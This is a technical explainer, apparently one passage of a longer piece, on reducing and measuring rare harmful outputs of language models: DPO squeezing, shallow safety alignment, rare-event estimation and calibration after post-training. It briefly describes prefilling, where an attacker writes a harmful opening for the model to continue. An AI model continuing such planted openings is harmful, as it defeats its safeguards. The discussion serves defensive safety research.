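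The gate may stop the downward push on rare harmful responses too early. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, plain DPO lowered the rejected responses by only 0.88, and the gated version that moved them least left them 0.08 higher than before. Mouiche and Bahi did not test safety, and left the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work. Their evidence that the gate improves answers is that gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons made by two AI judges on 30 prompts.

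*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are already easy to tell apart from good ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but training can still push hard against the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. It proposes using an existing training method that favours regions where the loss is flatter, which its theory predicts will reduce squeezing.

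The problem also extends beyond DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to GRPO. In *SPS* (2026), Huo, Wang and colleagues trained models on maths with GRPO and found that more training did not steadily increase the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. They attribute this to squeezing. They then alternated GRPO with a phase that trains the model to imitate a sample of its own earlier attempts, favouring the unlikely ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the 128-attempt score on one competition benchmark to 63.3%, 10 points higher than with GRPO alone.

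The imitation phase can include wrong answers, which does little harm in maths if it helps the model find new correct ones later. The same phase could make rare harmful responses more likely if it were used unchanged in safety training. A developer would need to restrict it to responses that are unlikely but harmless, which would again require a judge that can recognise harm.

### Why training falls on the first few tokens

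Even when the model samples a harmful response, some tokens in that response receive much more training than others. Earlier research found that safety training mostly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response and leaves later predictions close to the base model's. This makes the model vulnerable to prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the start of a harmful response and the model continues it. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why training concentrates on the early tokens.

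Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a response once the model has written its first $t$ tokens, averaged over all the ways it might continue. Young proves that the gradient of the average harm, which tells training how to adjust the weights $\theta$, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

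where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The covariance asks whether the tokens that a change in the weights would make likelier are also the ones that lead to more harm. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing.

A model might start 1% of its responses with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry", where every "Sure" response turns out to be harmful and no "Sorry" response does. The expected harm is 0.01 before the first token, then becomes either 1 or 0 and stays there, so all the training signal falls on the first token. Young calls the position after which harm is settled the harm horizon, and proves that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

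Harm is rarely settled so sharply in practice, so Young also measures how much each position matters by the average squared change in $h_t$. Positions where this average is small can contribute only a small gradient. Summed over a whole response, these averages equal the variance of harm, which is $p(1-p)$ for a yes/no judge. At a harmful rate of one in a million, the variance is also about one in a million, so there is very little signal in total, wherever in the response it falls.

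The outer average in the formula adds another obstacle. If the model could still refuse after writing "Sure", later tokens would affect the harm, but the formula weights their effect by how often the model starts with "Sure". As training makes that opening rarer, the model gets less practice at recovering from it.

The smallest change that meets a low target can be a shallow one. If the first few tokens determine whether a response is harmful, the exponential tilt changes how the model chooses those tokens and leaves its later choices exactly as they were. The rate of harmful outputs is then low when the model writes its own opening, but it may not be low when an attacker writes the opening.

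Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the developer optimises them. This holds for the idealised optimum but is less certain for a real network, because the same weights produce every token and training on the first token may also improve or worsen later ones. Young acknowledges that the theorem describes where the training pressure falls, not where behaviour changes. A separate result about how far the trained model ends up from the base model at each position assumes a small penalty on harm and a simplified family of models.

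To create a signal later in the response, Young proposes showing the model harmful openings of different lengths and penalising it for failing to recover. The added penalty is

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - \pi(\text{recovery token} \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $Q$ supplies the harmful openings and recovery tokens are words such as "Sorry". The penalty's strength is $\mu$, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, reduces it at later positions. In the ideal solution, the odds of a recovery token at position $t$ beyond the horizon rise by a factor of $e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}}$.

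If the base model recovers from an opening once in a thousand times, $\mu = 6.91$ and $\gamma = 1$ raise this to one in two. This is a large change to the next-token distribution, 2.76 nats. But the model almost never writes such an opening by itself, so the change adds very little to the average KL divergence of its ordinary responses, as long as training can confine it to those openings. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the change weakens with each token, and by the fiftieth it raises the odds of recovery by only 4%.

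Young's case for this objective is theoretical, but it would explain why some existing ways of adding training data helped. If the base model almost never recovers from a harmful opening, the penalty may have to be impractically large. A network may also be unable to learn to recover from every harmful opening, and stopping halfway is sometimes worse than finishing a response with the necessary context. Young recommends that safety tests check whether models recover at several points in a harmful response, as well as whether they refuse at the start.

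## How is a rate of one in a million measured?

The obvious way to measure a harmful-output rate is to draw many responses, have a judge label them, and count the harmful ones. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses include no harmful one is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a developer who sees no harmful responses can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million responses with no harmful one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which is a little stricter and takes 3.7 million. If one response is harmful, even the first bound takes 4.7 million.

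Published tests are often far too small to measure a rate of one in a million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which Schoen and colleagues found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a model trained not to scheme. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

Estimating a rate takes more samples than bounding it. With $k$ observed failures, the typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so an error of 10% requires a hundred failures. At a rate of one in a million, that means sampling a hundred million responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest about a million samples for a rate of one in 100,000, which would give about ten failures and an error of roughly 30%.

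The sample size also depends on whether the developer wants to bound the average rate over all traffic or the rate for each harmful request. Three million randomly chosen user prompts, with one response each, are enough to bound the average. Bounding the rate separately for each of the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used would take nearly a billion responses.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

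Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. Among three million responses, it will flag about 3,000 harmless ones and at most about three harmful ones. The measured rate would be about 0.1001%, compared with 0.1% for a perfectly safe model. But the number of false alarms typically varies by about 55 through chance alone. The developer would need around four billion responses to distinguish this difference from chance, and would also have to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within one in a million.

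People can recheck the 3,000 flagged responses, which removes most of the false alarms if the reviewers are reliable. This doesn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed among the other 2,997,000. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful outputs, the bound after a clean test rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$. To measure that 80%, the developer needs a representative sample of the model's harmful outputs, which is hard to collect because the model almost never writes them.

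Reichherzer and colleagues ran into a judge error of this kind. They asked Qwen3-8B to write a program that converts a data file, and an automatic test checked whether the program rejected a malicious file. They counted 5 failures in 50,000 responses from one fine-tuned version of the model and 8 in 100,000 from another. All 13 programs used the safe loading function but failed the test because they didn't handle the resulting error properly, so the counts contained no demonstrated case of the dangerous behaviour.

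The methods below save samples, but what they estimate is how often the judge flags the model's outputs. None of them corrects the judge.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a different model, the proposal model, which produces harmful outputs often. The developer then corrects for the switch. Each response that the judge flags gets a weight, which is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal model. Unflagged responses count as zero. The average over all $n$ draws estimates the target model's rate:

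$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{proposal}}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a flagged response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one in a million of the target model's responses is harmful and half of the proposal model's are, with every harmful response made more likely by the same factor. Each harmful response drawn from the proposal model then has a weight of two in a million. About 500 of 1,000 draws are harmful, so the average weight, counting harmless draws as zero, is about one in a million, with an error of around 3%. Sampling directly from the target model would take a billion responses to reach the same precision.

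The estimate is correct on average for any proposal model that can produce all of the target's harmful outputs, but it can still be badly wrong in nearly every run. For example, a target model might insult users in two ways, one with probability 0.2 in a million and the other with probability 0.8 in a million, while the proposal model uses the rarer insult half the time and the more common one only once in a million responses. A run of 1,000 draws will almost always miss the more common insult and give an estimate of about a fifth of the true rate. About one run in a thousand will include it and give an estimate hundreds of times too high.

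Angell and colleagues build their proposal model by activation steering. They record the target model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes makes it more likely to comply. Strong steering produces many harmful responses, but often ones that the target model would hardly ever write. To keep the proposal close to the target, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the target's, and they can also let the steered model write only the first few tokens before the target takes over. They try many settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the setting whose outputs best match the target's own harmful outputs.

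With 1,000 weighted samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. For rates around one in ten thousand, 500 weighted samples were enough, which is 5% of the number used for direct counting. They reported similar savings for sycophancy and hallucination, and the savings were larger where the behaviour was rarer. However, direct counts are a weak check at the lowest rates. Ten failures in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison leaves out requests where the direct count was zero. Estimates around one in a million have therefore not been confirmed by counting.

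Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They change the model's weights to make the event more likely, but do so less strongly when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. The training uses a smooth proxy for the event, so it needs no examples of the event itself. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute used for training. Even so, with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. An event such as "gives dangerous advice" is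 also harder to turn into a smooth training signal than the appearance of a token.

Liu and colleagues estimate the rate without a proposal model. They draw every token from the target model and generate many responses in parallel, each with a weight. At intervals they group the unfinished responses by the model's internal activations, copy those in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. If one response with a weight of 0.01 becomes 50 copies, each copy carries 0.0002. The total weight on harmful responses is then correct on average, even if the grouping is poor. A developer can also relabel the same responses if the definition of harm changes, whereas a proposal model built for the old definition may miss the new harms.

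Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) was the first careful test of such methods on language models, though on a much simpler problem. They fed random inputs to models with one to four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They used more than four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each method about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling over inputs outperformed methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate its tail. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that the extrapolation methods are still useful when search is infeasible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, for example, no feasible search will find an input that gives a particular output, but treating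 the output as random gives its probability immediately.

### Extending a line between two models

A developer who has just made a model safer still has the less safe version, and the difference between the two shows which way to push to bring the failures back. At each token, one can define a family of models by

$$\ln \pi_\alpha = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}} - \ln \pi_{\text{tuned}}) - \ln Z_\alpha.$$

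Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the reference model. Positive values go past the reference model and make the failure even more common. Logit-path extrapolation measures the failure rate at several values of $\alpha$ where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithms of those rates, and extends that line to the model of interest.

If a failure depends on a single choice between two tokens, each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. The logarithm of the rate is then almost linear in $\alpha$ while failures are rare, and it must flatten as the rate approaches 100%. For longer responses, it may not be linear even when failures are rare. Suppose that one kind of failure has a rate of one in ten million in the target model and grows tenfold with each step along the path, while another stays at one in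 a million throughout. Where failures are common, nearly all are of the first kind. Extending a line through those points back to the target model gives an estimate of one in ten million, which is one eleventh of the true total.

Reichherzer and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that needs labels at only one value of $\alpha$. In their running example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes with a function whose running time doesn't depend on the input. A response fails if it uses a plain equality test, which can leak information through its timing. They scan many values of $\alpha$ without labels, using the KL divergence from the reference model to judge where failures are common but the line has not begun to flatten. They then draw and label 1,024 responses at that value, of which 124 were failures in the example.

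The same responses also give the slope, so one batch is enough to draw the line. The slope of the logarithm of the failure rate is the average of $\partial \ln \pi_\alpha(y \mid x)/\partial\alpha$ over the failing responses, and this derivative can be computed exactly for each response from the two models' token probabilities.

Across 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. The lowest rates tested were a few in 100,000, more than ten times one in a million. For short pieces of code, importance sampling was slightly more accurate than the line, with a typical error of 1.19-fold compared with 1.36-fold, but it needed about four times as many labels. It did much worse on longer programs when the amplified model failed in different ways from the target. On one task, the amplified model's failures included none of the target's failing programs, and importance sampling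 gave an estimate more than 60 times too low, while the line's estimate was 1.3 times too high.

On another task, however, the line's estimate was eight times too low, and for an earlier checkpoint on the first task it was five times too high. The line's accuracy also depends on where the labelled batch is sampled. With the batch one unit of $\alpha$ closer to saturation, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three.

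### Does KL divergence predict the failure rate?

The scan works because KL divergence and failure rate moved together in these experiments. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on the same model, prompt and type of failure. They had trained three towards failure and three against it. The same $\alpha$ had quite different effects with different adapters, but when they plotted failure rate against KL(amplified, reference), the six curves roughly lined up over about a ten-thousandfold range of failure rates.

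This can happen because KL divergence is the sum of two parts, one from the shift between harmful and harmless outputs and one from changes within each group. If the changes within the groups are small, the divergence depends almost entirely on the starting rate and the new rate, and all six adapters had the same starting rate. From a starting rate of one in 100,000, for example, the shift between groups contributes 0.0036 nats if the new rate is 0.1% and 0.83 nats if it is 10%. The way the adapters line up suggests that changes within the groups added little divergence, or similar amounts for each adapter.

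This evidence is about making failures more common and doesn't carry over to suppressing them. When suppressing failures, the minimum divergence barely depends on the target rate, so even in the ideal case KL could hardly distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in ten billion. A real fine-tune also changes harmless outputs, which adds divergence unrelated to the failure rate. The curves for different prompts or failures might not align either, because their starting rates would differ. Reichherzer and colleagues caution that in longer responses, changes within the groups can distort the relationship even on a single prompt.

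### Forecasting the worst prompt

A harmful output can also be rare because the prompt that triggers it is rare. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. An existing forecasting method scores each test prompt by the probability that the model fails on it, fits a line to the highest scores, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied this method to toxic prompts from real conversations and found that it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested.

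The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In the main test, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret, and this training divided the squared forecast error by about 60. Comparison models were trained only to lower the probability of a leak. Both methods cut the highest leak probability on held-out passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude. Out of 16 everyday prompts, the original model answered 15 normally, the forecast-trained models 14 to 16, depending on the run, and the comparison models 0 to 9. The comparison models most often stopped after their reasoning without giving an answer. They were trained for 8,000 steps instead of 200, to match the total computation, so the difference in objective may not be the only cause.

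The KL measurements depended heavily on where in the response the researchers took them:

| Training | First generated token | First token of the reply, reasoning switched off | Normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast training | 0.0064 nats | 1.35 nats | 14–16 of 16 |
| Direct reduction of leaks | 0.95 nats | 2.44 nats | 0–9 of 16 |

The first generated token is nearly always a marker that opens the model's reasoning, so a small change there is poor evidence that the answer has changed little. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the KL penalty at this marker in their first runs on the toxic prompts, and both methods badly damaged the models' replies. They later moved the penalty to the first token of the reply and added constraints that kept the risk scores near their original values. The new models answered normally on 79 of 80 everyday prompts, and the probability of an offensive opening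 on the worst held-out prompts still fell about fiftyfold. A large cut in risk did not require the damage seen in the earlier runs, at least for a harm that can be detected from one token.

### What can be guaranteed

Estimates can fail without warning, so a developer might prefer a guaranteed bound. Nazeri and colleagues get a lower bound by treating all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. A search guided by the model's activations looks for branches that the judge classifies as harmful and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true rate because the search can only leave harmful branches out.

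They asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any substance on a short list. With about 1,000 tokens of computation, the search proved a rate of at least 4 in ten million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no failures, which showed only that the rate was between zero and 5%. The search's guarantee depends on the judge, here a word list, and it can prove that a model misses its target but never that it meets it. The upper bound still has to come from sampling, which requires three million clean responses.

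### The margin below the target

A model whose true rate is one in a million has a 5% chance of producing three million responses without a failure. To pass this test four times in five, a model needs a rate of about one in 13 million. A larger test requires a smaller margin. With 30 million responses, the developer can accept up to 20 failures, and a model with a rate of one in 1.8 million will pass four times in five. An estimate that may be off by a factor of 16 requires a margin similar to the smaller test's.

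How much this margin distorts the model depends on how well the developer can recognise harm. The table uses the earlier example of normally distributed scores, with a cut-off and a starting rate of 0.1%, where a larger $d$ means that the scorer separates harmful from harmless outputs better. Its figures include the 0.001 nats or so for removing the harmful outputs themselves, which the earlier example left out:

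| Scorer | No margin | Margin for 30 million responses | Margin for 3 million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 2$ | 4.2 nats | 5.0 nats | 8.5 nats |
| $d = 4$ | 0.22 nats | 0.29 nats | 0.66 nats |
| $d = 6$ | 0.003 nats | 0.004 nats | 0.015 nats |
| Perfect | 0.00099 nats | 0.00100 nats | 0.00100 nats |

With a perfect scorer, the margin requires almost no extra change to the model. At $d = 4$, the margin needed with the smaller test triples the change to the model and lowers the share of harmless outputs that survive the cut-off from 80% to 52%. Drawing ten times as many test responses avoids most of the extra change and the loss of harmless outputs. If the scorer misses some harmful outputs in a way that caps the possible reduction, the margin may be unreachable however much the model changes, and no amount of testing will help until the developer finds a better scorer.

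## Does it make a model's confidence less reliable?

The smallest change that removes all harmful answers multiplies the probability of every other answer by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original probability of a harmful answer. With $p = 0.1\%$, an answer that had a probability of 70% now has 70.07%, and no harmless answer gains more than 0.1 percentage points. A model that was right 70% of the time when it was 70% confident therefore remains almost perfectly calibrated. Most questions have no harmful answer, so the probabilities of their answers don't change.

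An imperfect scorer can distort a model's confidence more, but only by a limited amount. If a filter based on the earlier scorer with $d = 4$ keeps 80% of the answers to every question, a confidence of 70% can rise to 87.5% at most. It would rise that far only if the filter rejected nothing but competing answers, which is unlikely because wrong answers to a history question, for example, rarely look more dangerous than the right one.

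The exception is a question whose correct answer is harmful. If a model answers a question about weapons correctly 60% of the time, gives a harmless wrong answer 30% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, filtering out the correct answer raises the wrong answer to 75% and the refusal to 25%. The model then gives a wrong answer with high confidence, but only to a question the developer didn't want it to answer correctly.

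A poor training method can harm calibration far more with the same target. In the four-output example of the squeezing effect, the probability of the most likely output rose from 70% to 98%. If that output was right 70% of the time, the model's confidence in it is now 28 percentage points too high.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Base models tend to be well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the pretraining loss, which is the average negative log probability of real text. If a model gave its likelier outputs too much probability in total, scaling down their probabilities would lower this loss, so training should correct the error. The argument supports only a weak form of calibration because it considers just one division of outputs, into likelier and less likely ones.

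OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) included calibration plots for a multiple-choice exam. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such plots. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

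More recent evidence comes from open models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base models with the post-trained versions that their developers released. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, with expected calibration error in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
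|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 2.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 2.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 3.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 6.3 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 5.9 | 19.1 |

Accuracy changed little, so most of the error comes from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. A rise of 50 points requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.5 between the two models' answers, and therefore a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats. Removing harmful outputs that occur 0.1% of the time requires a total variation distance of about 0.001 and a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats, and would require no change on questions like these. The smallest change that removes the harmful outputs is therefore hundreds of times too small to explain the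 rise in confidence.

The growth in calibration error also varies widely between developers, from about threefold for Llama to about 27-fold for the smallest Gemma model in the table.

These figures use the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, which chat users don't normally see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these probabilities can be well calibrated when the confidence a model states in words isn't, or the reverse. Expected calibration error also has weaknesses. It depends on how the researcher groups the answers. It also gives a perfect score to a model that is 70% confident on every question and right 70% of the time, even though that confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

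### Averaging the two models

Hu and colleagues found that they could recover some of the lost calibration by taking a weighted average of the base model's weights and the post-trained model's. This needs no further training. For Gemma-3-12B, the results were:

| Share of post-trained weights | Exam accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction-following | Hard maths | Safety score on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
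| 0% | 42.4% | 2.4 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 40% | 44.3% | 21.9 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 70% | 43.2% | 35.2 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 43.0 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 100% | 39.8% | 53.3 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

With 40% post-trained weights, the model did better on the exam than either original and recovered about 60% of the lost calibration, but it followed instructions only about half as well as the post-trained model. The trade-off was better for Gemma-3-27B. With 90% post-trained weights, its calibration error fell from 47.8 to 34.1 points and its exam accuracy rose by two points. Its maths score stayed the same, and its instruction-following score fell by three points.

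Averaging Gemma-3-12B's weights with those of its base model removed safety much faster than overconfidence. Mixing in 10% of the base weights removed about two-thirds of the safety gain but only a fifth of the calibration loss. At 40%, the safety gain was gone, but the calibration error was still nine times the base model's. A model can evidently be overconfident without being safe. The more important question here is whether a safe model can avoid overconfidence. Averaging can't answer it because it changes everything that post-training did at once.

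Hu and colleagues' argument that a mixture is at least as safe as the already public base model doesn't quite hold for their own Qwen2.5-7B results, where every mixture scored slightly worse than the base model on toxicity.

An older fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores for the answers by a constant, chosen on labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy. It never changes which answer ranks first, so it can't improve accuracy, which Hu and colleagues count as a limitation. This isn't a drawback for a developer with a harm target, because software can rescale the reported confidence without changing the generated text, so the rate of harmful outputs stays the same. The developer needs labelled examples for each task, and rescaling doesn't help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

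### Which part of post-training does the damage?

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to an answer's meaning, however the answer is worded. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two models were better calibrated.

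Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. DPO's loss isn't proper, and neither is a reward for correct answers. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 70% of a group of questions and its second choice on the other 30%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it is calibrated but gets only 58% of the questions right. Always giving the first choice gets 70% right, so a reward for correctness pushes the model towards complete confidence. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 hardly helps, because the model that maximizes the penalized reward still gives the first choice 99.2% of the time. A fixed penalty on harmful outputs, by contrast, gives both answers the same reward, so their probabilities stay at 70% and 30%.

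Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested this kind of reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, using only the correctness of the final answer as the reward. Nothing in this reward concerned harmful outputs, yet average confidence on a competition benchmark rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five maths benchmarks, the average results were:

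| | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probabilities | Overconfidence, token probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.435 |
| After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.372 |

Total calibration error fell on both measures of confidence because accuracy rose faster than confidence, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as calibration degeneration. Overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose on one measure but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 on the other, the model's stated confidence. The overconfidence figure that rose is larger than the total error, so they presumably averaged it over those groups alone. Accuracy was about three points lower in the runs where the model also had to state its confidence. The experiment shows that a reward can make a model surer of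 its wrong answers even without a harm target.

They go too far in arguing that, without a term that encourages variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, including the filtered distribution. Their second result is more convincing. If a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher when it is right, a training step that raises accuracy also raises confidence, which works against better calibration. This is a conflict between training steps, and it doesn't rule out a model that is both accurate and calibrated.

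Ma and colleagues trained a model whose stated confidence came much closer to its actual accuracy. The model solves the problem and then states its confidence, and training rewards the two parts separately. The solution is still rewarded for being correct. The confidence is rewarded for being close to a blend of whether that solution was right and how many of the model's eight attempts at the problem were right. Accuracy averaged 60.8%, slightly above ordinary GRPO, and the calibration error in stated confidence fell to 0.128. An earlier method that combined correctness and calibration in a single reward had a similar calibration error, 0.139, but only 56.5% accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning can also repair calibration after preference optimisation. In its comparison of four methods, plain DPO had the worst calibration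 and the proposed fine-tuning had the lowest error in confidence.

### When repeated answers stop revealing doubt

A user who can't see a model's probabilities can ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) examined what happens to this method when post-training makes the responses more alike. Liu collected ten responses to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. All ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared wording, and for 79% when a second model compared their meanings.

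On those questions, any measure of disagreement is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't spot errors better than chance. Individual token probabilities still carried a little information. A measure of their spread rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 60% of the time, and 72% of the time on a set of school maths problems.

Losing disagreement among a model's answers removes a warning sign that rescaling can't restore, though identical answers aren't a calibration failure if they are correct. The size of this effect also depended on the training recipe. The share of questions with only one group of answers rose from 1.0% in the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5% in the post-trained version. In the Mistral lineage, it was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for Tulu-3, whose post-training also included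 DPO, so preference training doesn't have to cause a large loss of disagreement.

### A loss that no method can avoid

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model must be miscalibrated to have a low rate of one kind of error. These errors are about arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts such facts, so a model can learn one only if it appears in its training data.

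If 20% of the facts in the training text appear exactly once, then by the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts in new text from the same source will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Almost all of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so about 20% of the statements it makes are false.

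The theorem turns this into a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\geq\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3\rho}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents, $n$, and $\rho$ is an upper limit on the number of true statements per plausible false one. The documents must be independent draws from a fixed source, with at most one such fact in each and no errors. After training, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true, and must have the same expected frequency in real text. A looser version allows some unseen statements to be likelier than others, at the price of a larger third term.

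To calculate miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them and compare how often each group appears in the model's output and in real text. More precisely, they spread each group's real frequency evenly over its members and take the total variation distance between the result and the model's distribution.

For $M = 20\%$, a developer who wants at most 5% false statements must accept about 15 points of miscalibration. With a hundred million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact and $\delta = 1\%$, the last two terms total less than 0.1 points. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which raises the third term to 0.82, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues fixes this problem and extends the result to models that respond to prompts. For birthdays, with $M = 20\%$ again, a 5% error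 rate and a hundred million training examples, its bound requires about 13 points of miscalibration, though it measures miscalibration at only one probability threshold.

Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than $M$, so nobody can prove a much stronger bound in general. Their model has no other use, since it only outputs known facts and random unseen statements at fixed rates.

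### Why recognisable harm escapes the theorem

The proof depends on the model's inability to tell true unseen statements from false ones. A filter that can't separate the two groups has a reduction factor of 1, however strict it is. The model can then generate fewer false statements only by generating fewer unseen statements of every kind, which changes its output by many percentage points. A judge that can recognise an insult or instructions for a weapon can remove just those outputs.

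Kalai and Vempala make a similar distinction among factual errors. They see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. A model also doesn't have to contradict a document the user supplied, because the system can check its answer against the document and discard mistakes.

An invented drug dose or a false accusation against a real person may be harmful only because it is false, and may look just like a true statement. If the judge counts such outputs as harmful, meeting a very low target rate could require a large change to the model, unless the system looks up facts.

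### Saying "I don't know"

Even then, a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, so by their theorem it must be miscalibrated. The theorem measures miscalibration against the training text. If a model says "I don't know" to the 20% of questions where it lacks the fact, and the text would have given the fact, the model differs from the text by about 20 points. But it can still be right every time it answers, and a user would call its confidence completely reliable.

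Abstaining still changes the model a good deal. Raising "I don't know" from 1% to 16% of responses can cut false statements from 20% to about 5%, but it requires a change of at least 0.31 nats. This is about 300 times the change needed to remove a recognisable harm that occurs 0.1% of the time.

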